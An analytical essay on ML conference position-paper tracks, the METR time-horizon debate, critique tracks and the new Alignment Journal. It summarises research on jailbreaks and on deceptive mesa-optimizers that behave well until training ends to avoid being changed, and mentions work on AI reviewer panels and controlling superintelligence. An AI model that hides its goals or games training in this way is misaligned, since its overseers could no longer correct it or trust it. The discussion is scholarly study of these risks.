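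In the alternative views section, Ball and Hackemann raise a closely related objection, that governments wanting to censor AI have other means, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. They don't answer it, though they could have replied in a sentence that a ban is obvious to everyone, whereas a model that answers most questions well but leaves out a few facts keeps its users and may never make them suspicious. They make a similar point about manipulation earlier in the paper.

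They do answer the objection that laws protect people from such misuse. Laws help only where courts are independent and governments are willing and able to enforce them. In the United States, the Constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

At the other extreme, some people might want to stop alignment research altogether, and Ball and Hackemann consider two arguments for doing so. The first is that nobody expects Microsoft to check what people write in Word. The second is that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, can help people living under censorship, as virtual private networks do. They reply that poorly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides, that criminals could use unrestricted models, and that alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

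This answers the case for stopping all alignment research, but it skips the harder question of whether some of it should slow down. Making models resist jailbreaks protects the public from criminals, but it also removes a way around censorship, so progress in this research also helps censors. Jailbreak resistance is the clearest case of the conflict in the title, yet the paper discusses it mainly as part of a view the authors reject.

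Their proposals don't deal with it either. They call for tests that can detect political bias and missing information without a company's cooperation, for competition between many model providers, for better public education, and for researchers to be more honest about possible harms. They criticise ICML for letting authors cover familiar impacts in a stock sentence. The tests are the most useful proposal, because existing tests tend to cover only a single country, a few topics or the divide between left and right. But a researcher could support all of this and keep developing the same methods.

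### What took the place of experiments

How much support a position paper needs depends on what it claims. Jha and colleagues rely on definitions and examples, which is adequate because they claim only that some work on one kind of alignment harms another. A single real example is enough to show that, and training that makes a model's reasoning look harmless is a fairly good one. To claim that such conflicts are common, they would need to survey many methods.

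Ball and Hackemann rely on laws, news reports and other people's audits. A few reliable cases from these sources are enough to show that censorship through AI is happening. But no number of cases would show that alignment research had made censorship easier, because that requires a comparison with what censors could have done without the research.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on a chain of causes, supported by economic statistics and historical analogies, and their forecast requires every step to be true. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. The steps in this forecast aren't independent, since very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once, so the chance could be higher than it would be if they were independent. Even if it were far lower, the title would still be accurate, because a 5% chance of permanent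 disempowerment would be an existential risk.

A research team could test Jha and colleagues' example about hallucination within months by reducing hallucination in the same model with several methods and checking after each one whether the model had become better at recognising tests. Evidence about the forecast will take much longer to gather. If AI reduces labour's share of income in some countries before others, researchers could check whether governments there become less responsive to their citizens than governments elsewhere. By the time the answer was clear, citizens there might have lost some of the influence they would need to act on it.

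## What happens after a position paper is published

ICML and NeurIPS justify their position tracks largely by the discussion they hope the papers will start. Some of that discussion, such as talks and blog posts, is easy to see, but it is much harder to show that a paper changed what anybody did. One 2026 ICML paper made a claim about AI progress that later measurements showed to be wrong. ICML has no regular way to tell readers of its proceedings when this happens.

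### Talks and posters

Most position papers are presented as posters, like most main track papers. ICML 2026 scheduled its posters in sessions of 1 hour 45 minutes. The poster format suits an argument fairly well because a sceptical visitor can interrupt.

A minority of position papers are presented as talks. ICML's *Oral 1B Positions* lists one such session from July 2025, which Wagstaff moderated. Four 15-minute talks filled the hour, so any questions came out of the speakers' time. One talk presented a causal inference paper that NeurIPS later used as an example of a borderline position paper. None of the four papers disputed another. ICML could easily pair authors who disagree, such as the two groups from 2026 that wrote about deceptive AI, one on preparing for it and the other on the weak evidence for deception.

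It's unclear whether the NeurIPS chairs delivered the new formats and communication advice they promised authors in 2025. Brunelle (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025*, describes a position paper session with three ordinary talks, one of them a recording because the speaker had trouble travelling. But these notes cover one visitor's experience of one day, and a visitor wouldn't have seen any private coaching.

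The notes are a small example of the discussion the chairs wanted. One speaker presented the EU's AI Act as a way to make innovation respect people's rights. Brunelle was torn because EU lawmakers seem as likely to be captured by special interests as American ones.

### Looking for influence

ICML and NeurIPS have published figures on submissions, reviewing and acceptances for their position paper tracks, but not on citations, replies or effects on policy. The published figures therefore can't show whether the tracks achieve their main purpose.

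Citation counts for position papers and main track papers are hard to compare, because researchers often cite a main track paper for its method and a position paper to support a claim. Many papers also circulate long before the conference. A longer version of the gradual disempowerment paper had been online for about six months when ICML met in 2025, so its critics may never have seen the conference version. It would be better to compare accepted position papers with rejected ones that received similar scores, since authors can post both online. The conferences have the scores to do this.

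Effects on conferences are also hard to trace. Jaeho Kim, Yunseok Lee and Seulki Lee, who won an award at ICML 2025, want authors to rate their reviews and reviewers to earn formal credit for good ones. A month after their talk, NeurIPS surveyed position paper authors about the quality of their reviews. The organisers could easily have had the same idea independently, so the survey isn't evidence of influence.

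Influence on policy would be easiest to trace for papers that introduce a distinctive term. A speaker in the session Brunelle attended proposed the legal label "Designated Addictive System" for services whose main goal is to maximise how much people use them. Companies would have to show that such a service is safe before launching it, and allow public audits afterwards. If that phrase appeared in a bill, researchers could trace it to the paper, but lawmakers could adopt most positions without borrowing any recognisable wording.

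It is easier to see the influence of a chart by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The ICML paper disputes what this chart shows.

### How METR measures progress

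METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, or an expert's estimate where METR lacks reliable data. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times.

For each model, METR estimates how the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

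p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

Here t is the task's length, β is how sharply success falls with length, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works.

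METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates. The logarithm of h rose in almost a straight line from 2019 to 2025, which means h grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months.

### The case for a slowdown

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February preprint of their ICML paper, fitted a different curve to 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025:

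h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

In this formula, d is the release date, and the fit determines γ, δ₁ and δ₂. The S-shaped curve starts out almost exponential, rises fastest at its inflection point, then slows and levels off at γ. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote.

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve typically misses the data by only about five minutes, so the fit implies that horizons would never get much above four and a half hours.

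Ge and colleagues' curve fits well but mostly describes the last few models, because they minimised squared errors in minutes. An error of 50% on GPT-4's horizon of about four minutes adds only 4 to the total squared error, whereas an error of 10% on GPT-5's adds almost 190. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so the early years count as much as the recent ones. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make a direct comparison unfair, and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

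Their second model treats a system's capability as the product of the basic language model and its ability to reason in writing before answering, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves can grow exponentially at first, then ever more slowly, and finally level off. METR's straight line might therefore come from several technologies taking over from one another, with no guarantee that another will follow.

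In this model, basic capabilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The model also allows growth to continue if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether to expect one. If growth continues, a defender of the model can always say that a breakthrough must have happened. To rule this out, Ge and colleagues would have had to specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

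### What later measurements show

| Model | Figure published | 50% time horizon | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Used to fit the S-curve |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | Not used in the February preprint |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | New tasks, mostly with estimated human times |

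The S-curve was already wrong by the date on the preprint. Seven weeks earlier, METR had published a figure for Opus 4.5 that was above the curve's implied maximum. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the next jump, to about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain because METR had so few long tasks by then, but even the bottom of its confidence interval was above four and a half hours.

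In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November it published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

These results also count against the second model. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's figure, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, or about a quarter of a 40-hour work week. The second model predicted a shorter horizon than that.

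Growth had not passed its inflection point in June 2025, and it has since sped up. Ge and colleagues were right in one sense that exponential forecasts are fragile, because METR's original trend was also badly off, but that trend was too slow.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But dividing 40 hours by 2.3 gives about 17 hours, nearly four times the S-curve's maximum, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

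Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with the scale. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. If anything, this makes the recent growth more impressive.

Work that is harder to score provides better evidence for scepticism. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is close to what position track reviewers do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons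 extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

This is a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of real jobs that AI can do. But it doesn't support the claim in the ICML paper, which was about the shape of METR's own trend.

The paper's title made things worse. The February preprint's title was a question with the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis", and its text described continued exponential growth as plausible. Under ICML's rule about titles, the paper became "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". A title such as "Forecasts of Exponential AI Progress Are Fragile" would also have met the rule and held up much better.

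The paper doesn't seem to have become a standard reference in the debate either. Nguyen and Fithian reviewed earlier work in October 2026 and named eight critiques and extensions of METR's method, including posts on Substack and online forums, but not this paper. This is weak evidence, since it is a single omission only three months after the conference.

### Why corrections don't reach the proceedings

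In June 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track and explained why machine learning conferences rarely correct their record. Journals have standard ways to publish critical comments and corrections, and can force a retraction. The largest machine learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a paper after publication, and no way for anyone to attach a correction. Authors can withdraw a paper, but they hardly ever do.

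Critics therefore publish elsewhere, and many readers never see their criticism. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that a paper on a new training method had compared it with a badly tuned competing method. He reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Even peer-reviewed criticism may get little attention. A reply to one well-known paper appeared in the online journal *Distill* and has about 2% as many citations as the original.

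Main tracks sometimes accept refutations. But reviewers who don't care about the original paper may find the criticism uninteresting, and reviewers with ties to it may be hostile.

### The proposed track

The new track would publish criticism of influential papers, including those with correct results but misleading conclusions. For example, some researchers predicted that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. They had trained each new model only on its predecessor's output. When others mixed in real data, as developers would in practice, the models hardly got worse.

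Under the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues, critics would have to address a paper's central claims, support their objections with checkable evidence, and avoid attacking people. The original authors would have a special role in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Reviewing might not be fully anonymous, since the evidence could include public exchanges between the two sides. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot and note that NeurIPS created its datasets track for similar reasons.

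The paper considers three objections. The first is that main tracks already publish important refutations. The paper replies that this happens too rarely and unreliably, which seems plausible, but it admits that parts of its case rest on anecdotes and personal experience.

The second objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and the third is that the critiques could be wrong. The proposed answer to both is strict criteria and a chance for the original authors to respond. These measures would help, but the original authors also have the strongest motive to defend a bad paper, so the area chair would need to know the subject well.

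Reviewers' time may be the biggest obstacle, though none of the objections is about it. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves argue that conferences have too few qualified reviewers. Checking a refutation means reading two papers and perhaps rerunning experiments, so a new track would make the shortage worse.

Researchers can publish criticism without a new track. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites studies that try to reproduce earlier results, and AAAI's main track for 2027 accepts critical contributions. Researchers could also answer Ge and colleagues with another position paper. ICML's next deadline is 22 January 2027, two months after METR's update, so the answer would appear about a year after the original. The proceedings would not link the two papers.

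A paper with a failed forecast needs a dated note next to it rather than a retraction, because the authors did nothing wrong by making the forecast. Since 2026, ICML has published the reviews of accepted papers, so readers can already see objections raised before publication. Letting authors and critics add short notes afterwards would take far less work than a new track, although somebody would have to moderate them.

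## Whether theoretical alignment work now has a formal home

Theoretical alignment work uses definitions, models, proofs or arguments to study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Some of it has always suited a main track, and since 2024 position tracks have provided a venue for more of it. But papers in both kinds of track are expected to reach a certain kind of conclusion, so a careful analysis that ends with neither a theorem nor a recommendation is still hard to place.

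### Which work fits which track

The table sorts theoretical work by its main contribution, according to the 2026 rules at ICML and NeurIPS.

| Kind of work | Position track | Main track |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Only in support of a position | Yes |
| Formal model without a main theorem | Only in support of a position | Probably |
| Mathematical definition | Only in support of a position | Yes, or the NeurIPS evaluations track |
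| Distinction drawn in words | Yes, if a position depends on it | Rarely |
| Problem statement | Yes, if it argues that people should work on the problem | Yes, if it includes results |
| Research agenda | Yes, if it argues for a direction | Unlikely |
| Exploratory reasoning without a settled conclusion | No | No |

Theorems are the simplest case. NeurIPS tells reviewers of main track "Theory" papers to judge mainly whether the proofs are correct, and to weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result. An author who proves that something is impossible can choose "Negative Results" instead. Reviewers will expect the result to contradict a widely held belief, but the author doesn't have to offer a way around the impossibility. Submitting either paper to the position track would be risky, because NeurIPS may reject work there that clearly meets another track's criteria.

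A formal model is a mathematical description of a simplified situation, used to work out what would happen in it, sometimes without a general proof. The Alignment Journal, which opened to submissions in October 2026, gives an example in its published plans. Aryeh Brill's "A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence" describes an AI system with limited capacity, which it can use for circuits that each handle a single task or for circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. Small systems do best with only single-task circuits, and general abilities appear abruptly above a certain size. Brill's solution is approximate, so the paper is closer to an illustration than a theorem. NeurIPS would probably still classify it as Theory, because its guidelines give credit for a rigorous new framework.

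Papers that mainly contribute a definition are harder to place. NeurIPS lists "Fairness Through Awareness", a 2011 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, as an example for its evaluations and datasets track. The paper relies heavily on theory and includes an algorithm, but its main contribution is to define a new fairness metric. By the same reasoning, a mathematical measure of how readily an AI system lets people correct it might belong in that track, though few theorists would think to submit it there.

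Submissions to Theory require mathematical rigour, so a distinction drawn only in words doesn't fit there. A paper making such a distinction has to argue for a position that depends on it, which is how the paper by Jha and colleagues on competing meanings of "alignment" got into ICML.

Researchers can publish problem statements through either the position paper track or the main track. A 2026 ICML position paper on protecting children argues that researchers should work on the open problems it lists. A main track can accept a mathematical problem presented alongside a result. For example, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proved under what conditions very wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs. Based on this result, they proposed such networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of explaining how AI models work. A reviewer could accept their paper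 for the proof even if she doubted that the conjecture mattered.

Research agendas are about what should be done, but many are mainly a group's plan for developing its own approach. Such a plan with a recommendation added at the end would be a poor fit for a position track, because ICML discourages technical papers with "a minor persuasive element". Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme that seeks mathematical guarantees for safe AI agents, could write a position paper arguing that more people should seek such guarantees, but she would have to publish most of the mathematics elsewhere.

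Exploratory reasoning fits neither the position tracks nor the main track. Both position tracks expect authors to defend a clear claim, and main track reviewers at NeurIPS consider whether a paper is complete or still in progress. The guidelines require strong support even for "Concept & Feasibility" papers, whose ideas are too big for one paper to validate, and contrast them with workshop papers, whose ideas may be only partly supported. These rules are reasonable because reviewers can't judge whether an argument supports a conclusion the author hasn't reached.

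### "Risks from Learned Optimization" as a test

In June 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors posted "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" as a preprint and as a series on the Alignment Forum. It became one of the most influential papers in alignment without appearing in conference proceedings.

Training searches through possible models for one that scores well on an objective the developers have chosen. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting model might itself search for actions that achieve some goal, and called such a model a "mesa-optimizer". Its goal needn't match the developers' objective, because many goals can produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose a fruit-picking robot trains in an orchard where everything red is ripe. It might learn to pick ripe fruit or to pick anything red, and its developers might not find out which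 until it encountered a red object that wasn't fruit, such as a glove.

The paper therefore splits alignment into two problems. Developers have to choose an objective that reflects what people want (outer alignment) and make sure the model's own goal matches it (inner alignment). The paper also discusses which tasks and training methods make mesa-optimizers more likely, and when one would deceive its developers. A model might do so if it cared about what happened after training, understood that training would change it if it behaved badly, and expected training to end. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ended.

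The paper contains no experiments and no main theorem. Its definitions are mostly in words, so Theory would suit it badly. Concept & Feasibility, which allows conceptual arguments, might suit it better. But under the guidelines, authors should also choose evaluations that show the idea's wider significance, and this paper has no evaluations.

Researchers who later tested part of the 2019 analysis had an easier route to publication. In 2022 ICML's main track published a study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played well but had not learned to pursue the coin. The experiment doesn't show that the agent searched for actions internally, so it supports only part of the analysis.

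To meet the ICML 2026 call for position papers, Hubinger and colleagues would need to organise their paper around a recommendation. One possible title is "Position: Developers Should Not Assume That Models Adopt Their Training Objectives". They would also have to say what evidence would count against their position. For example, the case would be much weaker if researchers could look inside many capable models and never found anything like a goal. In an alternative views section, they could answer the objection that neural networks learn large collections of habits instead of searching for actions. Their call to action could be for developers to test models in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different behaviour.

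"Risks from Learned Optimization" is almost 40 pages long and would have to be cut drastically to fit ICML's limit of eight pages of main text. Most of its analysis of when mesa-optimizers arise would have to go into appendices, which reviewers may skip.

If Hubinger and colleagues had been required to make a recommendation, the greatest loss would have been the paper's neutrality about how likely the danger is. They worked out what could go wrong if training produced mesa-optimizers, and people who disagreed about whether that would happen could still use the same terms and argue about the same conditions. A recommendation would have forced them to defend a view about its probability in 2019, when there was very little evidence. Reviewers might reasonably have rejected the recommendation, and the paper's distinctions would have been lost along with it.

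Some of the changes would have been improvements. The objection about habits deserves a full answer, and a list of tests might have led to experiments sooner.

The NeurIPS position track would need fewer changes. It allows nine pages, doesn't require a call to action and seems to accept titles that don't recommend anything, so "A Good Training Objective Does Not Guarantee a Good Learned Goal" would probably be an acceptable title. A position track could therefore have published the paper's central argument, but not the full analysis that made it useful.

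### How good a home are position tracks?

Unlike forums, position tracks require several people to read a paper and explain their objections, and they give accepted papers a permanent version that other researchers can cite. They also reach more varied readers, such as someone who works on optimisation and may never visit the Alignment Forum but might stop at a poster. NeurIPS wants its track to include perspectives that "would otherwise not find a place in the NeurIPS proceedings", which describes a lot of conceptual alignment work.

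On the other hand, authors have to fit their argument into eight or nine pages and hope for a reviewer who knows the subject. Conferences in general have trouble matching papers with specialist reviewers. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of an annual conference, has just replaced that conference's single deadline with year-round submissions. It explained that when a conference assigns all its reviewers at once, it often has to choose them by availability rather than expertise.

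The journal also complained that a conference's criteria can shift slightly each year because its chairs change. Position tracks changed more than that in 2026, when ICML added the call to action to its criteria and NeurIPS replaced all of its criteria and banned AI-written text. Many of the changes were improvements, but an author who revised a rejected paper for the following year had to satisfy different rules.

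New chairs can fix most of these problems, for instance by recruiting more specialists, but dropping the requirement to take a position would turn the track into something else. Position tracks therefore suit strategic arguments and conceptual arguments with practical consequences, but are a poor fit for work meant mainly to help people think more clearly about a problem.

### Does a position paper help a career?

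A position paper's value on a CV probably depends on how closely an employer or funder looks. National ranking schemes grade whole conferences, so one who only counts papers at top conferences would count a position paper in full. One who reads the titles will see "Position:" on an ICML paper, though not on a NeurIPS one, and may discount it as opinion.

A position paper may provide little evidence of whether its author can prove theorems or run experiments. That is a better reason to discount position papers than low selectivity, at least at NeurIPS, which accepted a much smaller share of position papers than of main track papers in 2025. For a job in AI policy, though, a position paper might be more relevant than a main track paper.

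Research institutes advertise position papers. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, for example, listed the ICML 2026 talk on how censors could use alignment methods. But this is weak evidence that such papers help researchers get jobs or grants, because listing a talk takes much less commitment than hiring or funding someone. The rules that hiring and grant committees follow, or the CVs of people they chose, would be much better evidence.

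A position paper gives researchers a formal publication for career progression, which the Alignment Journal's founders say workshops don't provide. Position papers may help philosophers and lawyers less, since their fields usually value journal articles more than conference papers.

### Other conference tracks and journals

The contribution types that NeurIPS introduced in 2026 probably help theorists more than the position track does, because under them, main track reviewers aren't supposed to demand experiments from everyone. They also carry some risk, because reviewers judge a paper by the type its authors chose, which nobody can change after submission. If an author submits a new framework as Theory, reviewers may consider the mathematics too thin, even though the same paper might have done well under Concept & Feasibility. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* welcomes interdisciplinary work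 that doesn't fit existing categories, but authors still have to pick one.

In AAAI's alignment track, a purely conceptual paper is at a disadvantage because reviewers also look for evidence that an approach is useful. A critical argument may do better in AAAI's main track.

Journals are another option, and journal papers can now reach the conference audience too. NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers from three journals a place at its December meeting. But most of these papers appear from their titles to be about methods or mathematics, and none of the three journals specialises in alignment.

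Some alignment theory is close to philosophy. For example, researchers use decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, to ask what a very capable AI system would do. A new journal for such work opened in August, according to LMU Munich's *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy now accepts submissions* (2026). It covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI and charges authors nothing, but machine learning researchers are unlikely to read it regularly.

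### What the Alignment Journal is for

The Alignment Journal is the most direct attempt to give theoretical alignment work its own venue. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, announced it in *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026). They wanted it to publish work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference.

The founders consider traditional journals slow, expensive and unfamiliar with alignment. They say conferences focus too much on short-term capabilities and too little on long-term understanding, and that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. In their view, workshops filter papers badly and cost a lot to attend, while forums are fast but only the most popular posts get expert scrutiny.

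Much of this matches what happened at NeurIPS in 2025, when about a third of position track reviewers were unresponsive. The complaint about capabilities is weaker than it used to be. It applies to a main track that rewards benchmark scores, but not to a position track or the Theory guidelines, under which new algorithms don't have to outperform existing ones. The founders also offer little data on how much good theoretical work conferences reject.

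The Alignment Journal's scope is close to the work that the conference tracks leave out. It covers claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, including theorems, formal frameworks and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". "Risks from Learned Optimization" would fit that description well, without being shortened or having a recommendation added. The scope also includes failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed, so the journal could publish some exploratory work that conferences would rarely accept.

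The journal complements position tracks more than it competes with them, because it is less open to position papers. The editors decline agendas and position essays without review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and they are currently unlikely to review papers on governance or the effects of AI on society. The gradual disempowerment paper might therefore be out of scope, although its co-author Jan Kulveit is one of the journal's eight senior editors.

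Authors may also be able to publish in both. The journal accepts expanded versions of conference papers if they go much deeper and add something new, such as further results or significant new analysis. Restoring background material that an author cut to fit eight pages wouldn't be enough.

### Paid reviews and published summaries

The founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 for each paper. They suggested starting with $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review. A reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary of the paper. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

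This scheme rewards quality more than speed, which suits conceptual papers. For the 20-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $500, while finishing a week sooner earns only $100. But long papers cost more to review, so an editor on a tight budget has a reason to prefer short ones. The founders think this preference can be appropriate because long papers take more of a reviewer's time. It would still be unfortunate if editors came to avoid long papers at a journal partly meant for work that is too long for conferences.

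They list several other risks. Reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of their work, editors may favour their friends, and outsiders may suspect researchers of pocketing charitable money. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept payment.

A small trial of paying reviewers was fairly encouraging. For the 2025 proceedings of ILIAD, a conference series on alignment, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for a summary, which came to about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The trial had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference's deadlines may have motivated reviewers as much as the money did.

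Large conferences would struggle to copy the scheme. The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable. At that price, it would have cost about $2.4 million to review the 791 position papers that remained at NeurIPS after it rejected others for AI-written text in 2026.

The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", may be the better idea. One reviewer writes a few paragraphs on the paper's contributions and weaknesses and who should read it. Authors can ask for changes and can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the final wording.

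In one example from the trial, Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent that follows a certain decision theory would avoid changing its own decision procedure. Herrmann said the main contribution was probably a formal definition of a fair decision problem. He warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions and that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". Readers can't learn any of this from a position track's decision to accept a paper. A review summary like this would be especially useful for conceptual papers, which readers can't judge by a headline result.

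### Objections to the journal

A commenter on the announcement thought that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, including work whose conclusions are unclear even to its author. The reply was sympathetic but cautious, on the grounds that the journal could only review a subject well if it had a good editor for it, and that even a slight impression of "softness" could hurt a new journal in a technical field.

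The journal has since added moral philosophy to its scope and recruited the philosopher Seth Lazar as a senior editor. But it still requires arguments to be precise enough to be wrong, which excludes much of what the reader had in mind. That rule is probably right for a journal, which needs some basis for rejecting papers, but it means the earliest stage of conceptual work will stay on forums.

Another reader objected that "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name for the scope. This reader has, for example, studied which AI systems would be safe even if they didn't share human values. The objection is fair, but the name matters less than whether researchers doing such work realise they can submit it.

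A third worry was that AI companies might fund the journal to make their capability tests more prestigious. The reply was that the risk of bias outweighed the benefit of company money, though the journal might consider personal donations from employees. Most of the first year's money came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations. The editors also decline capability tests that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance, which addresses the worry about prestige. They will still need firm rules on conflicts of interest, because one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and one adviser works on safety at OpenAI.

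Someone else suggested that authors put down a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers judged their paper worthless. The Alignment Journal has chosen a softer approach to AI-written submissions. It expects to let authors use AI freely and to treat a detector's result as a reason for an editor to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection. NeurIPS took nearly the opposite approach for its 2026 position track, which Lazar co-chaired. The journal's approach is workable while submissions are few, but it would be much harder for an editor with hundreds of papers to screen.

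### Where the journal stands

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. The journal's homepage then listed four papers under review. Two still had no reviewers, one had one of the two it needed, and the fourth had two of the three it needed. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, whereas NeurIPS scheduled 20 weeks between its 2026 position paper deadline and its decisions.

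Three of the four papers are mainly mathematical. One proves when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even if no individual reviewer is aligned. Another models how an AI system that pursues an imperfect substitute for human values could cause a catastrophe. The third extends a theorem showing that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their environment. All three could plausibly have been submitted to a main track as theory papers.

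The fourth, "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review", surveys more than twenty proposed ways to control superintelligent AI and concentrates on their limitations. NeurIPS excludes literature reviews from its position track, and the paper contains no new method or theorem for main-track reviewers to assess. It is the only one of the four that clearly lacked an existing venue. Four papers are too few to show what the journal will publish, especially as it had previously considered papers by invitation only. If most later submissions also present theorems, the journal will mainly give authors better reviews of work they could already publish elsewhere.
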